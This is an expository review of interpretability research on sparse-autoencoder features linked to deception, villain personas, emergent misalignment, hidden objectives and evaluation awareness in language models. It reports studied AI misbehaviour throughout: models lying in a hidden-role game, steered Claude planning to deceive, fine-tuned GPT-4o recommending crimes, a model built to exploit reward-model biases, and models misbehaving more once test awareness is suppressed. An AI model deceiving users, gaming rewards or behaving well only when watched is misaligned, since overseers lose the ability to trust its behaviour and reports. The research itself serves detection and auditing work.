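In 2024, Templeton and colleagues searched their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and found several features related to dishonesty, including these four:

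| Feature | Features in the SAE | Typical text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1 million | Black-ops missions, donations under a false name |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 1 million | People who feel torn or face a quandary |
| Treacherous turns | 34 million | Online platforms that add advertising once they dominate a market |
| Biding time and hiding strength | 34 million | Film characters who wait years for revenge |

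Researchers steered Claude by fixing a feature's activation at a multiple of its highest value in the SAE's training data. When they fixed the secrecy feature at five times its highest value, Claude planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. It wrote this plan in a scratchpad, a space for reasoning before the answer.

In a test of internal conflict, Claude was asked to forget a word. Claude can't do this while the word is still in the conversation, but it claimed that it had. The internal-conflict feature was active just before the false answer. When the feature was set to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. This feature would be a confusing signal of deception, since ordinary activation preceded the false answer, while much stronger activation produced the honest one. Activating a different feature, for openness and honesty,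 also made Claude tell the truth.

Templeton and colleagues describe no steering experiment for the treacherous-turn or biding-time features. They found that steering usually needed activations outside the normal range to produce interesting results, perhaps because related features normally activate together and the experiments changed only one. Their experiments therefore show that two directions can change what Claude says, but they don't show what the features do within the normal range.

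"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns against inferring too much from the existence of deception features. A model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying to anyone. Claude's training text contained many stories of betrayal, so it would be surprising if the model had no features for betrayal. The paper also says that its results do not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

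It's unclear whether any of the four features would also appear in a different SAE. The three SAEs all had different widths, so no two of them differed only in seed. Templeton and colleagues mapped the features near internal conflict in all three dictionaries. One region of the map concerns balancing trade-offs and is close to another about opposing principles and legal conflict. Emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. But they describe only the themes of these regions and don't name a counterpart to the internal conflict feature in either of the larger SAEs. The "San Francisco" feature split into narrower features as the dictionary grew, and internal conflict could have split too. If it did, nobody knows which of the narrower features would make Claude admit that it remembered the word.

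They describe no such neighbourhood for the other three features, although readers can look for one in their interactive map. Comparing labels would be a poor substitute, because the same feature can be labelled in different ways. The main text calls one feature "treacherous turns", while an appendix calls it "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", so someone who searched a second SAE's labels for "treacherous" could easily miss its counterpart. The same appendix lists ten features under deception and social manipulation, nine from the largest SAE, one from the smallest and none from the middle one. The list is a selection, so the middle SAE may well have such features too.

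### A game that rewards lying

A more direct test is to make a model lie and see which features fire. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a text game based on Secret Hitler. The model secretly plays the Fascist leader, and the Fascists win if the other players elect it president. The researchers wrote the first five rounds in advance. In the sixth, the other players ask the model directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

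All 38 models that DeLeeuw and colleagues tested lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the rate of lying varied; Grok 3, for example, lied in 2 of 10 games. The game produced many clear false statements, but DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that models deceive spontaneously, because they prompted the models to play ruthlessly to win.

They then examined Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 features. They searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood" and checked whether the matching features were active in the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one feature, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

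That one feature may not have detected the lies either. The game's text is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a secrecy feature could fire whether the model lies or tells the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report activation rates, and they leave additional control conditions to future work.

The deception features were similarly inactive when Gemma read examples from an earlier study, in which a simulated stock trader hides its use of inside information from its managers. But GPT-4, not Gemma, had written those lies, so a feature that fires when Gemma itself deceives someone would not be expected to fire on them.

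### Trying to steer the lie away

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to prevent the lie. They used Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company whose online dashboard let them adjust features between −1 and +1. They renamed the two teams Snails and Slugs to avoid political associations. They adjusted more than 100 features, including ones labelled as deception, dishonesty and scheming.

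The model was secretly the leader of the Slugs but kept claiming to be a Snail. Steering with the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop it from lying at either −1 or +1. Steering did work on simpler concepts. For example, steering with a feature for bananas could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text barely coherent. Raising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Only a feature for people falling for tricks could make the model lie on a prompt where it otherwise did not.

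Sometimes the model kept lying but changed the form of the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues think the features may influence how the model expresses deception more than whether it deceives. They also suspect the labels are at fault. But they ran only a few trials per setting, and although the features they picked by label failed, other features in the SAE might have worked.

### Why the features may have stayed silent

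The labels could be misleading. Ordinary text contains many descriptions of other people's deception, so the "deception and betrayal" feature might respond to novels about traitors. Its label would then be accurate, but there would be no reason to expect it to fire when Gemma outputs "I am a Liberal". A feature whose label doesn't mention deception might fire on lies instead.

The concept could also be missing from this dictionary or split within it. An SAE with 16,000 features might be too small to include a feature for strategic lying, or it might represent bluffing in games separately from lying to a customer. A narrower feature for games with hidden roles might also absorb the concept, firing in those games in place of a general deception feature.

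A third explanation is that Gemma has no single direction for strategic lying. It might combine information about its assigned role, its goal and what the other players know. In that case, no SAE would find a single feature for the lie, regardless of seed or width.

Finally, Gemma may represent this lie differently from deceiving a user, because its prompt was to win a game in which lying is part of play. The features that did not activate here might still activate on lies outside games, but that needs a separate test.

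Retraining the SAE could distinguish between the first three explanations. The experiment would need four kinds of transcript: a Slug claiming to be a Snail, a Slug admitting its role, a Snail telling the truth, and a Snail claiming to be a Slug. A feature that tracks the assigned role would fire in both Slug cases. A feature that tracks the words "I am a Snail" would fire whether they were true or false. Only a feature for lying would fire on both false claims and neither true one.

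Researchers would then train new SAEs on the same layer with several seeds and several widths, because the published Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed. In each SAE they would look for the feature that best separates true claims from false ones, ignoring labels. They would also train a linear probe on the raw activations. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Original SAE | New SAEs | Linear probe |
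|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading labels | One feature with an unrelated label detects the lies | Usually a similar feature | Works |
| Concept missing or split | No single feature detects them | A single feature at some seeds or widths | Works |
| No single direction | No single feature detects them | No single feature | Fails, or works only on some kinds of lie |

If a dictionary had split deception into several features, each would fire on some of the lies, whereas if the concept were missing, there would be no such group of features. The last row is the hardest to establish, because a probe can also succeed by adding up several directions that the model treats as separate. Researchers would therefore also need to intervene along the direction that a successful probe finds.

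The search would also need enough transcripts. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with lying and fires on each transcript with probability one half. With five false and five true claims, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on exactly the false ones. Among 16,384 such features, about 16 would look like perfect lie detectors by luck. With 30 transcripts, the chance that any would is about 1 in 65,000.

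### Pooling many features

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a lie detector from 1,598 features of existing SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, all with labels containing words such as "lie" or "deceit".

Cundy and Gleave's dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with some background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the background. In one example, an app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. Cundy and Gleave took the maximum, minimum and mean activation of each feature, which gave 4,794 numbers per answer, and fitted a classifier to them.

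The classifier on the pooled features had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for a classifier on the raw activations. The raw activations were still much better with only 300 labelled examples. Cundy and Gleave had expected the features to have an advantage when examples were scarce, because the labels had already narrowed the search.

The gap does not measure how much information the SAE lost. The pooled classifier could use only features with deception-related labels, and other features may have contained useful information. It also summarised each feature over the whole answer, while the classifier on raw activations used only the last token.

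Features with such labels did not activate in the Secret Agenda game but worked reasonably well here. One reason for the difference is that a signal too weak to be useful in one feature can add up over many. Suppose 100 independent features are each slightly more active on lies, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. If their activations follow a bell curve, each feature has an AUROC of only 0.56, but their sum has an AUROC of 0.92. Real features are not independent, so reaching the same AUROC would take more features or better ones.

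The tasks also differed. Cundy and Gleave trained and tested on the same kind of lie, and Llama only read the answers, which other language models had all written. A detector that detects contradictions between an answer and the background would do well on this dataset but might miss strategic deception by Llama itself.

### SAE features and raw activations on Gemma

Moustafa, Feser and Mai tested whether such detectors work on other kinds of lie in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026). They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from Cundy and Gleave's dataset and tested them on four different sets of lies. They compared classifiers that used Gemma-2-27B's raw activations at layer 31 with classifiers that used the features of a Gemma Scope SAE on the same layer. The SAE had 131,072 features, and the classifiers could use all of them, whatever their labels.

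The left half of the table gives the AUROC of the simplest classifier, logistic regression. For the right half, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new classifier on one half of each test set and tested it on the other half. These classifiers used activations from after the lie, once the prompt included a question about whether the model's last response was deceptive and the prefilled answer "No".

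| Kind of lie | Other lies, raw | Other lies, SAE | Same lies, raw | Same lies, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

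Moustafa and colleagues conclude that SAE features perform about as well as raw activations. The left half of the table is poor evidence for this, because on three of the four sets both classifiers scored close to chance (0.50) or worse, and two detectors that don't work will also score about the same.

The right half is more convincing. Most of those classifiers were well above chance, and the SAE's features were never more than 0.03 behind. So this SAE preserved most of the information a linear classifier could use to recognise each kind of lie. But Moustafa and colleagues tested only one SAE at one layer and did no significance tests.

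The scores of 0.35 and 0.31 mean that the classifiers tended to rank lies and honest answers the wrong way round. Something that distinguishes an ordinary false statement seems to be reversed when a model falsely denies dangerous knowledge. The raw activations had the same problem, so the SAE did not cause it. If different lies have little in common inside the model, even a perfect SAE would have no general "deception" feature, and a feature found on one kind of lie might not activate on another, or might be misleading there.

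### How information survives a new SAE

Some algebra explains why a classifier that uses all the features could work on a new SAE even if a named feature disappears. A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a list of weights w and adds up the results, which gives the score w·h. An SAE writes h as Dz + c + e, where e is the part it fails to reconstruct. The probe's score is therefore

w·h = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c + w·e

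The first term is a sum of feature activations, with each feature weighted by the dot product of w and its decoder direction. The second term is a constant. So if the error e has little effect on the score, the features can reproduce the score almost exactly. This holds for any seed and width, even if no feature points in the direction of w.

On the circle from the first section, suppose north-east stands for deception. One SAE has features pointing east, north, west and south, so none points north-east. A point 30 degrees north of east activates "east" at 0.87 and "north" at 0.50. Multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives a deception score of 0.97. Suppose a second SAE, trained with another seed, has the same features turned by 45 degrees. One of them now points north-east and activates at 0.97 on the same point. Someone who searched for a deception feature would find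 one in the second SAE and none in the first, although both give the same score.

An SAE can have a small total error and still lose the deception score if much of that error lies along w. The equality also requires every feature, so it does not cover a detector that uses only features with certain labels. In a new SAE, those labels could fall on different features. The weights depend on D, so anyone who retrains the SAE must recompute them. The detector can still be rebuilt, but a company that had hard-coded a list of features or weights would have to replace it.

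The same reasoning makes pooled detectors less useful for explaining a model. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that SAE features as a group separated answers where Llama made an illegal trade from those where it refused. The features that differed most had labels about securities regulation, financial transactions, quantity fields and code for executing trades. These features may well have separated the answers by whether a trade took place, without representing deception.

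### Claims of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. During the exchange, they steered features from Goodfire's SAE whose labels referred to deception and role-play.

Suppressing the features made the model answer yes when asked whether it was conscious, and amplifying them made it answer no. Six features tested one at a time all had this effect. Berg and colleagues also steered two to four randomly chosen features from the group together. The model answered that it was conscious in 48 of 50 trials with suppression and in 8 of 50 with amplification.

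"Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing" argues that if the model's claims of experience were role-play, amplifying the role-play and deception features should have made them more common. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the model is role-playing when it denies experience. The paper does not claim that this is evidence of consciousness, and it notes that the model could produce such claims by imitating human writing without representing them internally as role-play.

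To test whether the features are related to honesty, Berg and colleagues applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and suppression scored higher in 28 of 29 categories. This is good evidence that the steering affects more than claims about consciousness. But a comparison between two steered versions can't show that suppression makes Llama more honest. If the unsteered model scores above 0.44, both kinds of steering make its answers worse, and amplification does more damage.

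Another possible explanation is that developers train many chat models to deny being conscious, and suppressing these features may weaken that training. Berg and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. The steering produced no claims of experience after other prompts, such as one about the history of Rome, and it had little effect on how the model handled violent, sexual or political requests. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that steering partly undid the training, and suggest comparing chat models with base models.

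DeLeeuw and colleagues' game gives another reason for caution. Their team and Berg's both used Goodfire's tools to steer a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" in Llama 3.3 70B, so it was probably the same feature. Suppressing it made the model claim to be conscious in Berg's study, but even stronger suppression in DeLeeuw's game did not stop the model from lying about being a Slug. The instruction to win no matter what may have overpowered the steering, but a feature that controlled honesty in general should have had some effect on such a plain lie.

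### What another SAE could add

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations, so if Berg and colleagues' vectors change what Llama says, they will do so whether or not another SAE contains them. The behavioural result therefore does not depend on the seed, but the claim that these vectors represent deception does depend on the SAE, because it rests on the labels of particular features. The same is true of the secrecy feature in Claude.

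Berg and colleagues averaged over ten random seeds for each setting, but these seeds varied the model's answers while the SAE stayed the same. The averaging therefore doesn't test whether the features persist across SAE training seeds or dictionary sizes. Six features with the same effect are also not necessarily six independent pieces of evidence, because they come from one dictionary. If their decoder directions are similar, steering each of them is almost the same experiment.

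A better replication would train several new SAEs on the same layer, choose features from each by a rule fixed in advance, such as certain words in the label, and steer all the chosen features on the same prompts. It would also steer unrelated features at the same strength and measure the unsteered model. Features that barely pass the usual matching threshold of 0.7 would match too loosely for this test.

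Researchers could also compute a direction without SAEs, using matched honest and deceptive answers, as they do for refusal. That would need a decent number of examples. Templeton and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect of their secrecy feature with a direction computed from only one or two examples of each kind, but failed.

If deception features from most of the new SAEs changed Llama's claims of experience in the same way, the label would deserve more trust. If only features that closely matched the original directions had this effect, whatever their labels, Berg and colleagues would have found vectors that control these claims but would have no good reason to call them deception features.

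## Persona and goal features

Persona features have more experimental support than deception features, because researchers can train a model to misbehave and then see which features change. A persona here is a character, such as a villain or a helpful assistant, that a model keeps up throughout its answers.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code as well. They called this emergent misalignment.

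In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Only the wrong answers, whether obvious or subtle, made the model broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

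Bad car advice doesn't mention bank robbery, so a model that recommends robbing a bank after being fine-tuned on such advice must have generalised from one to the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned many characters from its original training text. A character who gives reckless car advice might also recommend robbing a bank, so if fine-tuning makes that character more active, the model takes on all of its behaviour.

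### How OpenAI found feature #10

To look for these characters, Wang and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token, on 136 billion tokens. The activations came from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They then applied this SAE to the chat model before and after each fine-tuning, and narrowed down the features in three steps:

1. They averaged each feature's activation over 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it. They ranked the features by their mean increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
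2. They added each feature's decoder direction to the original model's activations, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment.
3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

Feature #10, named for its place in the first ranking, ultimately ranked highest. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

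Several kinds of evidence support the label "toxic persona". In web text, the feature fired most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about shelling mansions. In chats, it fired on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It fired most on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character, and distinguished these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. Its direction promotes words such as "killing" and "executions", and the steered model wrote in the style of a comic-book villain.

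The best support for the persona explanation comes from a model's written reasoning rather than from an SAE. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for incorrect answers. The terms "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT" sometimes appeared in its reasoning. Because o3-mini is a different model from GPT-4o, this does not confirm the label of a particular feature in GPT-4o.

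Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning would activate feature #10. Steering the original model with the feature made the wrong answers more likely in all the bad-advice datasets and the correct answers less likely in almost every case. Training on the wrong answers therefore reinforces whatever activates the feature.

Feature #10 is only part of the explanation. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Several of the other nine features had labels about sarcasm, and others were labeled with terms such as "understatement" and "first person narrative".

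The paper and its appendices describe only this one SAE, trained once, on one layer and at one width. Wang and colleagues used three random seeds for each fine-tuned model but kept the same SAE, so the experiments don't show whether feature #10 would reappear in a retrained one. A second SAE might split it into one feature for boasting soldiers and another for jailbreak characters. Each might rise less after fine-tuning and rank much lower than tenth.

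OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), used the same SAE to look for features that became less active. It reports that the feature with the largest decrease, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Reactivating it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. This result supports the idea that fine-tuning replaces one character with another, but the feature has not been tested in a second SAE either.

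### Similar features in four open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for persona features in four models with public weights. They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice in the same area. Subtracting one from the other removed changes that came only from the topic. Between 17% and 35% of the misaligned models' answers to general questions were misaligned.

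Most of the 200 features with the largest increase in each model and area had nothing obvious to do with misalignment, but four themes recurred in all the models: jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

Vetter and colleagues judged whether features were the same by comparing their descriptions. They took the descriptions from a public database or had a language model write them from the text that activated each feature, then sorted them by hand. They did not match decoder directions between models.

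They chose about 30 features per model by description and steered the well-behaved models with them:

| Model | Features in the SAE | Tested | Caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
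| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,000 | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

In the three smaller models, the chosen features caused misalignment in 2% to 5% of answers on average, compared with at most 0.2% for 50 random features from the same lists of 200. The descriptions therefore helped find features with an effect, although about 80% of the chosen features did not cause misalignment. How much a feature had increased after fine-tuning did not predict its effect.

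Subtracting the features worked less consistently. Steering against Gemma 3's jailbreak persona feature reduced misalignment from 35% to 5% in the model trained on medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the one trained on legal advice. The feature may therefore matter more for some kinds of misalignment than for others.

### The closest thing to a test with several SAEs

Three of the four Llama features and one of the five Qwen features that caused misalignment had already appeared in an earlier study. Vetter and colleagues used that study's SAEs, and the matching features have the same numbers in both studies, so the overlap is not an independent replication.

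One of the shared features, Llama's feature 130649, has two quite different labels, like the "treacherous turns" feature in Claude. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) described the feature as responding to grandiose, supremacist language common in extremist rhetoric. Vetter and colleagues later called it "propagandistic praise".

Arditi and Chen also trained four SAEs on layer 11 of Llama, each with different text: only web-style text, only chats, a mixture of both, and the same mixture with a little misaligned text added. The SAE trained without chats yielded substantially fewer features related to misalignment. They call this result preliminary, but it fits what Kissane and colleagues found for refusal.

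However, they compared only the overall results of the four SAEs, not individual features. The next step would be to take feature 87027, which makes Llama play an evil character, and look for its counterpart in the other three SAEs by comparing directions and effects. Finding a counterpart in all three would show that the feature survives a change of training text, which is a harder test than a new seed.

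In a comment on their post, Arditi and Chen report fine-tuning each model three times with different seeds. For Llama, 145 of the 200 features that changed most were the same in all three runs, including all ten that they had highlighted. This shows that fine-tuning changes similar features each time, but because every run used the same SAE, it doesn't test whether a new SAE would contain those features.

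Even if each highlighted feature is real, it describes only a small part of what fine-tuning changes. Arditi and Chen averaged the activations just before the model's answer and measured how fine-tuning changed that average. The closest highlighted feature had a cosine of 0.134 with this change, so it could account for under 2% of the change's squared length. All ten together would account for about 11% if their directions were at right angles to each other. Removing the ten still reduced misalignment considerably, so a small part of the change can have a large effect on behaviour.

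### Recurrence across models and across seeds

Finding "villain" features in several models is a different result from finding one of them again in a retrained SAE. Two SAEs for the same layer of GPT-4o decompose the same activations, so we can compare their decoder directions. We can't do this between Llama and Qwen because their activations have different numbers of dimensions, and even models with the same number usually have unrelated coordinates. Across models, we can therefore compare features only by their descriptions and their effects on behaviour.

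Recurrence across models is good evidence that persona features are not peculiar to GPT-4o or to OpenAI's SAE, but it cannot show that any particular persona feature is stable. If every model had a region of activation space for villains, and every SAE divided that region at random angles, researchers would find villain features in every model even though no individual feature would survive retraining.

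If feature #10 reappeared in 50 new SAEs trained on GPT-4o with different seeds, it would not be an accident of the starting weights. But it could still be peculiar to GPT-4o, or result from a bias that all 50 SAEs share.

A theme can also recur across models by chance, because researchers examine so many features. Suppose 1% of all features have descriptions related to jailbreaks, whether or not those features matter for misalignment. A random list of 200 features would then have an 87% chance of including at least one, and there would be a 56% chance that all four models' lists did. The steering results are more convincing than the shared themes, since random features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment.

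Models that share their original training allow a stricter comparison, because their coordinates should still be similar. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) copied a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model into another that shared only this training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, so the direction kept only a little of its effect.

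A direction for misalignment can also be calculated without an SAE. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues calculated one from aligned and misaligned answers, in the same way as the refusal direction. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better. It could therefore also serve as a fixed reference for features from different SAEs.

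### An audit of a hidden objective

A persona is how a model behaves, while a goal is what it is trying to achieve. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had several teams of researchers try to discover it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these biases from synthetic documents.

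According to an account by United Nations University, SAE features helped the auditors find these documents in several cases, including some where searching the training data by meaning had failed. In other cases, such a search worked about as well as the features. A team that could only chat with the model did not discover the objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the same task to AI agents and also found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to success.

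The auditors used one of the SAE's features to find documents that explained the behaviour. If another SAE had split that feature in three, the search might have taken longer, but the documents would still have been there. The auditors' conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the feature recurring in other SAEs.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* makes the stronger claim that some features were active when the model considered its hidden objective, even on innocuous questions. That interpretation depends on what the features represent. A feature for biases in reward models might be active whenever the model recalls information about those biases from its training, whether or not it intends to exploit them.

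A later forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared features on answers in which a replica of the audited model either hid or admitted its objective. The dataset has 3,573 pairs of such answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. But the paired answers also differ in wording, so some of the 43 features may respond only to the words of a confession. The count of 43 also comes from a single SAE, and a wider one could easily split the same difference across more features.

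### Evaluation awareness in system cards

AI companies publish system cards with new models to describe the models' abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has used SAE features in its system cards to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for features that became more active during training on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. Hua points out in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that these included features related to evaluations and to AI safety. One was labeled "Fake or suspicious content".

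In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers suppressed such features. On 50 simulated conversations, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature led to more concerning behaviour. In one, the unmodified model refused to train on personal data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced at the same strength.

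In a test on sabotaging research, the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 always said it was being tested and never misbehaved. Suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness raised misconduct to a few percent in that test, but misconduct stayed at zero in a test involving financial crimes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, in any of these experiments.

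Anthropic also computed directions without an SAE, by contrasting descriptions such as those of a real and a fictional scenario. Suppressing these directions also increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The overall result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one SAE, although this doesn't show that the "Fake or suspicious content" feature would reappear in another.

Anthropic itself raises the more basic objection that a direction could combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it would make the model less ethical whether or not it recognised the test. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the passages that activate the features nor the contrasting descriptions mention ethics, but can't rule it out. The features' natural activations also predicted misconduct only weakly.

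The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview again uses features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, with features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". To find features that mattered, Anthropic used gradients to estimate how much a slight change in a feature's activation would change the output. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, and suppressed them to see what changed.

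The evidence for persona and goal features rests on these SAEs:

| Model | SAE | What else was compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One SAE, 2.1 million features, middle layer of the base model | Fine-tuning data and seeds |
| Llama and Qwen (Arditi and Chen) | About 131,000 features each | SAEs trained on four mixes of text, for one layer of Llama; fine-tuning seeds |
| Four open-weight models (Vetter and colleagues) | 131,000 or 262,000 features | Models, and two or three layers in each |
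| Anthropic's audited model | Unclear | Searches of the training data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unclear | Directions computed without an SAE; an earlier version of the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SAE about two thirds of the way through the model | Unclear |

Of these comparisons, only the one on Llama is known to have changed the SAE while keeping the model and layer fixed, and it didn't follow individual features.

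### From an active feature to a goal

In one scenario in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Claude can delete incriminating files before a compliance check. Suppose the model's activation there is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for deleting files and one for compliance checks. As with the blue square, a first SAE merges them into a single feature, which fires at 1.41, and a second SAE has a feature for each, both firing at 1. The merged feature fires most strongly on passages that describe cover-ups, so its label is "avoiding suspicion".

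Someone using the first SAE would report that the model wants to avoid suspicion, while someone using the second would report that the same model is processing two topics. The model may be trying to avoid suspicion, but neither person could establish this from the activation alone.

The best reply, which also applied to Berg and colleagues' deception features, is that steering has the same effect whichever SAE supplied the direction. Subtracting the first SAE's feature at a strength of 1 makes the same change to the activation as lowering both of the second SAE's features by 0.71. If the model then leaves the files alone, that result holds whichever SAE is used to describe the change.

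This is strong evidence against the view that SAE features are meaningless. It supports the claim that the direction affects the model's behavior, but doesn't establish that the label is correct. The model might be leaving the files in place because it no longer represents the compliance check, or because it no longer represents deletion as an option. Lowering the second SAE's features separately could distinguish these explanations. If only the combination had an effect, treating it as a unit would be more reasonable, though it still might not be a goal.

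A feature's label can differ widely from its effect. In Gemma 2, a feature labeled "prescriptive gender morality" could make 35% of the model's answers misaligned. In GPT-4o, the feature that most increased sabotage of oversight had a label about descriptions of crimes.

The activity of feature #10 also doesn't always match a model's behaviour, so it can be a misleading measure of malice. Wang and colleagues found that the feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was wrong, before their tests detected any misalignment. They see this as a possible early warning. But after they retrained a misaligned model on correct health advice, the feature was still more active than at the start, even though only 0.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. Models fine-tuned on text written by people sometimes gave misaligned answers with little activity in the feature.

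A goal should also explain behaviour in new situations. If the audited model aims to satisfy reward models, it should exploit a bias it has only read about, even if this requires a kind of answer it has never practised, whereas a model that has only learned a set of habits should not. Researchers can test this without an SAE, so the result would not depend on how any dictionary divides the model's activations.
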